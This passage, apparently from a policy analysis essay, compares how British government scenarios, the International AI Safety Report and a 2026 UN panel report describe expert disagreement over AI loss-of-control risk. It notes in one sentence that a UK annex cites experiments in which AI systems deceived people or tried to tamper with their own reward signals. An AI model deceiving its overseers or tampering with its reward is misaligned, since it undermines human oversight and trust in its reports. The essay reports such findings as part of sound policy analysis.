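| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 |
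| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | Take-Off | 5 | 1 |

The average safety score is 3.2 in both sets of scenarios. The office made its most advanced scenario much more dangerous, but it also replaced a dangerous one with Augmented Growth, in which the economy booms and AI systems generally behave as intended, to give "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". The scenarios as a group therefore didn't get gloomier, although the key finding did. Capability scores are harder to compare because the scale moved with the technology. A score of 1 in 2026 still means systems substantially better than those available at the time.

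New evidence explains some of the change. The office rewrote its annex on uncertainties from scratch, and the new version cites experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which AI systems deceived people or tried to tamper with their own reward signals. The new annex is more balanced than the key finding. It states that no known method reliably makes models do what their operators intend, but also that existing methods "may prove adequate".

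Some of the firmness, however, comes from careless use of evidence. In its introduction, the Government Office for Science writes of AI systems "crossing critical thresholds in 2025", citing Anthropic's announcement of extra safeguards. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out such a crossing. The office also understates evidence. Its introduction reports that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which means it doubled about every three months. Yet the annex on uncertainties gives a doubling time of seven months, which would have produced an increase from four minutes to only about 40 minutes over the same period.

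New evidence doesn't explain why the sceptics are no longer mentioned, because the office cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, which says that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly". Political pressure also seems an unlikely cause, since it would probably have made the wording milder. The 2026 scenarios describe an American shift from safety towards growth, and note that only Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the joint principles of the 2025 AI summit.

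A change of people might explain the new wording. The 2026 project team included staff from the AI Security Institute, which the government founded after Annex A came out. The office had also consulted more than 70 experts for the earlier scenarios and Annex A, whereas the 2026 document names 16 outside experts who reviewed it or gave advice. The drafters may have reported fewer opinions because they consulted fewer people, or they may have deliberately left the sceptics out. The documents don't show which.

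### The same chair with different lead writers

Sören Mindermann was the scientific lead and Daniel Privitera the lead writer for the first two editions of the Safety Report. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl took over as lead writers for the 2026 edition.

Comparing the May 2024 and January 2025 reports is the best way to isolate the effect of new evidence, since the Chair, the leads and the rules stayed the same. Results from o1 considerably changed the wording on biological weapons, which had included a hedge about a missing test. The summary of expert opinion, which said progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, stayed almost the same despite the new evidence.

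The 2026 edition is harder to interpret because its lead writers, scope and evidence all changed together. It still seems fairly clear that new lead writers don't necessarily change the account of the dispute, since the edition kept the statement that opinion on loss of control "varies greatly". The change of lead writers may explain why the three groups of experts were reduced to two, but so may an ordinary wish to shorten the chapter.

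The narrower scope, which leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, gives contested future risks a larger share of the edition. This can make the edition seem more focused on them even where the wording is the same. Loss of control moved from section 2.2.3 to section 2.2.2 because the preceding section, on bias, was removed.

Government backing also changed. The UK government's press release for the 2025 edition named the United States among more than 30 countries that had mandated the report, but the advisory panel listed in the 2026 edition has no American nominee. This change didn't make the description of expert opinion on loss of control milder or more alarming.

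### The same scientist in February and July 2026

The 2026 edition and the UN report came out less than five months apart, but their press releases differ in emphasis. The International AI Safety Report (2026) said in its February release that "Many safeguards are improving", but added that risk management techniques "remain fallible". The UN warned in its July release that safeguards "cannot keep pace". Both statements can be accurate, since safeguards can improve and still fall behind.

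New evidence explains part of the difference between the reports, most obviously the box on Mythos. As argued earlier, it doesn't explain why the Panel left out the sceptics on loss of control, but several features of the UN process might.

Length is the simplest explanation for why section 3.4 of the UN report leaves out the sceptics, but expertise may have mattered more. The report has 58 pages, while the 2026 edition has more than 200, and section 3.4 had to cover security, wider systems and the environment in about three. A lack of space forces drafters to leave things out, but it doesn't explain why they left out the sceptics. The section on the economy is even shorter, at less than two pages, yet it contains the report's most precise account of a dispute between experts. At the launch, Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said that an economist on the Panel had gone through much of this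 material with the members.

The short schedule probably explains the slips and the mismatches between summary and body. The members had almost four months between their first meeting and publication, but Ressa said they wrote the report in "about a month and a half", according to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript of the launch. A rushed report can still include dissent. The Government Office for Science also worked quickly on its first scenarios and warned that it might have missed "certain evidence or perspectives", but it still reported what the sceptics thought.

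The Panel's wider subject matter left less room for each risk and brought in members whose main expertise is in other fields, such as child safety or farming. These members may have been content to leave the wording on loss of control to a few colleagues, though the report does not include a record of who drafted each passage.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may also have left out doubts because it wanted governments to act, but its report offers limited support for this explanation. Despite its mandate not to prescribe policy, the Panel writes that "Proactive investment is needed" to widen the range of languages and cultures in AI (section 2.2). It also lists possible measures such as regional AI safety institutes and joint PhD programmes (section 2.4). At the launch, Ressa described the report's strongest directional claim as a call to regulate the design of online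 systems instead of individual pieces of content. These passages come close to recommendations, but most of them are about capacity, languages and information. If the Panel had removed the sceptics to support a call for action on loss of control, that call would probably be more prominent in the report.

The bluntest call to action, "Do not wait", came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, not the Panel, in remarks published by the United Nations (2026). UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) printed his words above a list of the Panel's warnings, so a hurried reader could mistake them for the Panel's advice. The list also includes the claim that agents "will soon complete" programming tasks that take days or weeks, but omits the Panel's condition that the present rate of improvement continues.

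The remaining explanation is that the members had to agree. Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you don't drift toward the most alarming claim" but build towards the centre. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The need for agreement fits the lack of a date for human-level AI or a probability for loss of control, since members could easily have disagreed about the numbers. It could also explain why sceptics' views are missing, if members dropped opinions at both ends of the range.

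Ressa called the report's contents "the minimum we all agree on", but its disclaimer says no member has to endorse every point. If some members privately rejected the sentence about growing risk, that sentence went beyond what all 40 accepted. The need for agreement also can't fully explain the omission, because people who disagree about a danger can still agree that the disagreement exists.

### What the co-chairs said without the Panel

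The two co-chairs also issued their own message on the day of publication. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026) quotes them as saying that competition is leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated". In the press release, Ressa included risks "to our species" among those that were too high. The Panel's findings contain nothing as strong as either statement. The date and the evidence were the same, so the difference suggests that the other members, or the co-chairs' expectations of what those members would accept, moderated the report. The size of this effect is less certain, because people also tend to speak more freely in a personal message than in a scientific assessment.

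Bengio told reporters that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau. He saw no evidence of one, but said companies could "hit a wall" the next month. Others, he said, expect exponential progress to continue, and many fear that AI will speed up its own development. "I don't have a crystal ball," he said of how soon that might happen.

This is close to the range of scenarios in the 2026 edition. Bengio told the reporters that the UN report "really hammers" the uncertainty of future development, but the report has no comparable set of scenarios. Bengio, its best-known author, evidently still thought in terms of scenarios in July, so the omission probably doesn't reflect a change in his views. The institution and its way of drafting explain the omission better than new evidence does. It is unclear whether the same is true for loss of control, because nobody at the launch asked Bengio how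 many experts doubt it.

The British scenarios also complicate this explanation, because the Government Office for Science left out the sceptical view two weeks before the Panel did, without a 40-member panel or a UN mandate. Both groups of drafters may have decided by mid-2026 that the view no longer needed a mention, or they may have left it out for separate reasons.

### Do the reports give speculative risks too much weight?

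Critics have made this complaint since the beginning. The Government Office for Science reported that many experts wanted "more focus on addressing current AI risks", and the one recorded dissent in the interim edition of the Safety Report was partly about its negative tone. Arvind Narayanan, who reviewed the main UK paper and advised on the 2026 edition, and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Their argument would justify leaving out a probability but not the doubts, which readers need most if nobody can estimate the risk.

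The general complaint applies better to the 2026 edition of the Safety Report than to the UN report. The discussion of risks in the UN report's executive summary starts with sexual abuse material, deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots, and reaches "catastrophic outcomes" only afterwards. The 2026 Safety Report narrowed its scope to emerging risks, and defends this on the grounds that other bodies, including the UN Panel, now cover the rest.

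### Do they hedge too much to guide action?

At the launch, several journalists complained that the Panel would not tell governments what to do. A reporter from Agence France-Presse said that the IPCC had spent years describing climate science and "it didn't work". Another, from Al Jazeera, asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release.

Bengio replied that recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized". He argued that scientists should establish what is true and governments should decide what people want, because mixing the two distorts the truth. The UN has a separate forum, the Global Dialogue, for the second task. Ressa conceded that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and easily drowned out.

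This is a reasonable defence of not making recommendations, but it doesn't answer the complaint about hedging. A panel can state a probability without advising anyone what to do about it, as the UK government did in Annex B.

Ressa also said that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it, which states the evidence dilemma more fully than the Panel's executive summary does. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the report's core message is likewise that governments should neither wait for problems to emerge fully nor act hastily. Including either statement would have improved the summary.

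### Does drafting by consensus hide dissent?

The Fudan commentary suggests that someone who read only the UN report could easily miss that experts disagree about the likelihood of losing control of AI. The commentary doesn't mention this disagreement. It praises the Panel's members for reaching "a high degree of scientific consensus" on several core issues in a very short time, and treats this as the report's main value. It doesn't complain that the Panel exaggerated the dangers, but it does criticise some gaps. It notes that the Panel had only a few months and thin data on several subjects, and asks for more work on export controls, legal liability and the funding of AI in poorer countries.

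The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, arguing that governing AI was not the UN's business. The vote came months before there was any text to criticise, so it doesn't show whether the report is fair.

In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that a separate advisory council review the Panel's reports, with the power to "add footnotes of dissenting opinions" and to change the wording by a two-thirds majority. Bengio's case for keeping politics out is a strong argument against letting such a council rewrite the text. He told reporters that people who had seen the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries had advised the UN to separate science from policy.

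But his distinction between truth and preferences leaves out a third kind of disagreement, over how people perceive the danger. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) notes that the parties who must cooperate on AI differ in their "interests, values, and perceptions". Two scientists can want the same things, read the same studies and still perceive the danger differently. Footnotes written by the Panel's members would record such differences without giving governments any control over the text. A footnote could state, for example, how many of the 40 members thought a loss of control unlikely within ten years, without requiring any of them to change their mind.
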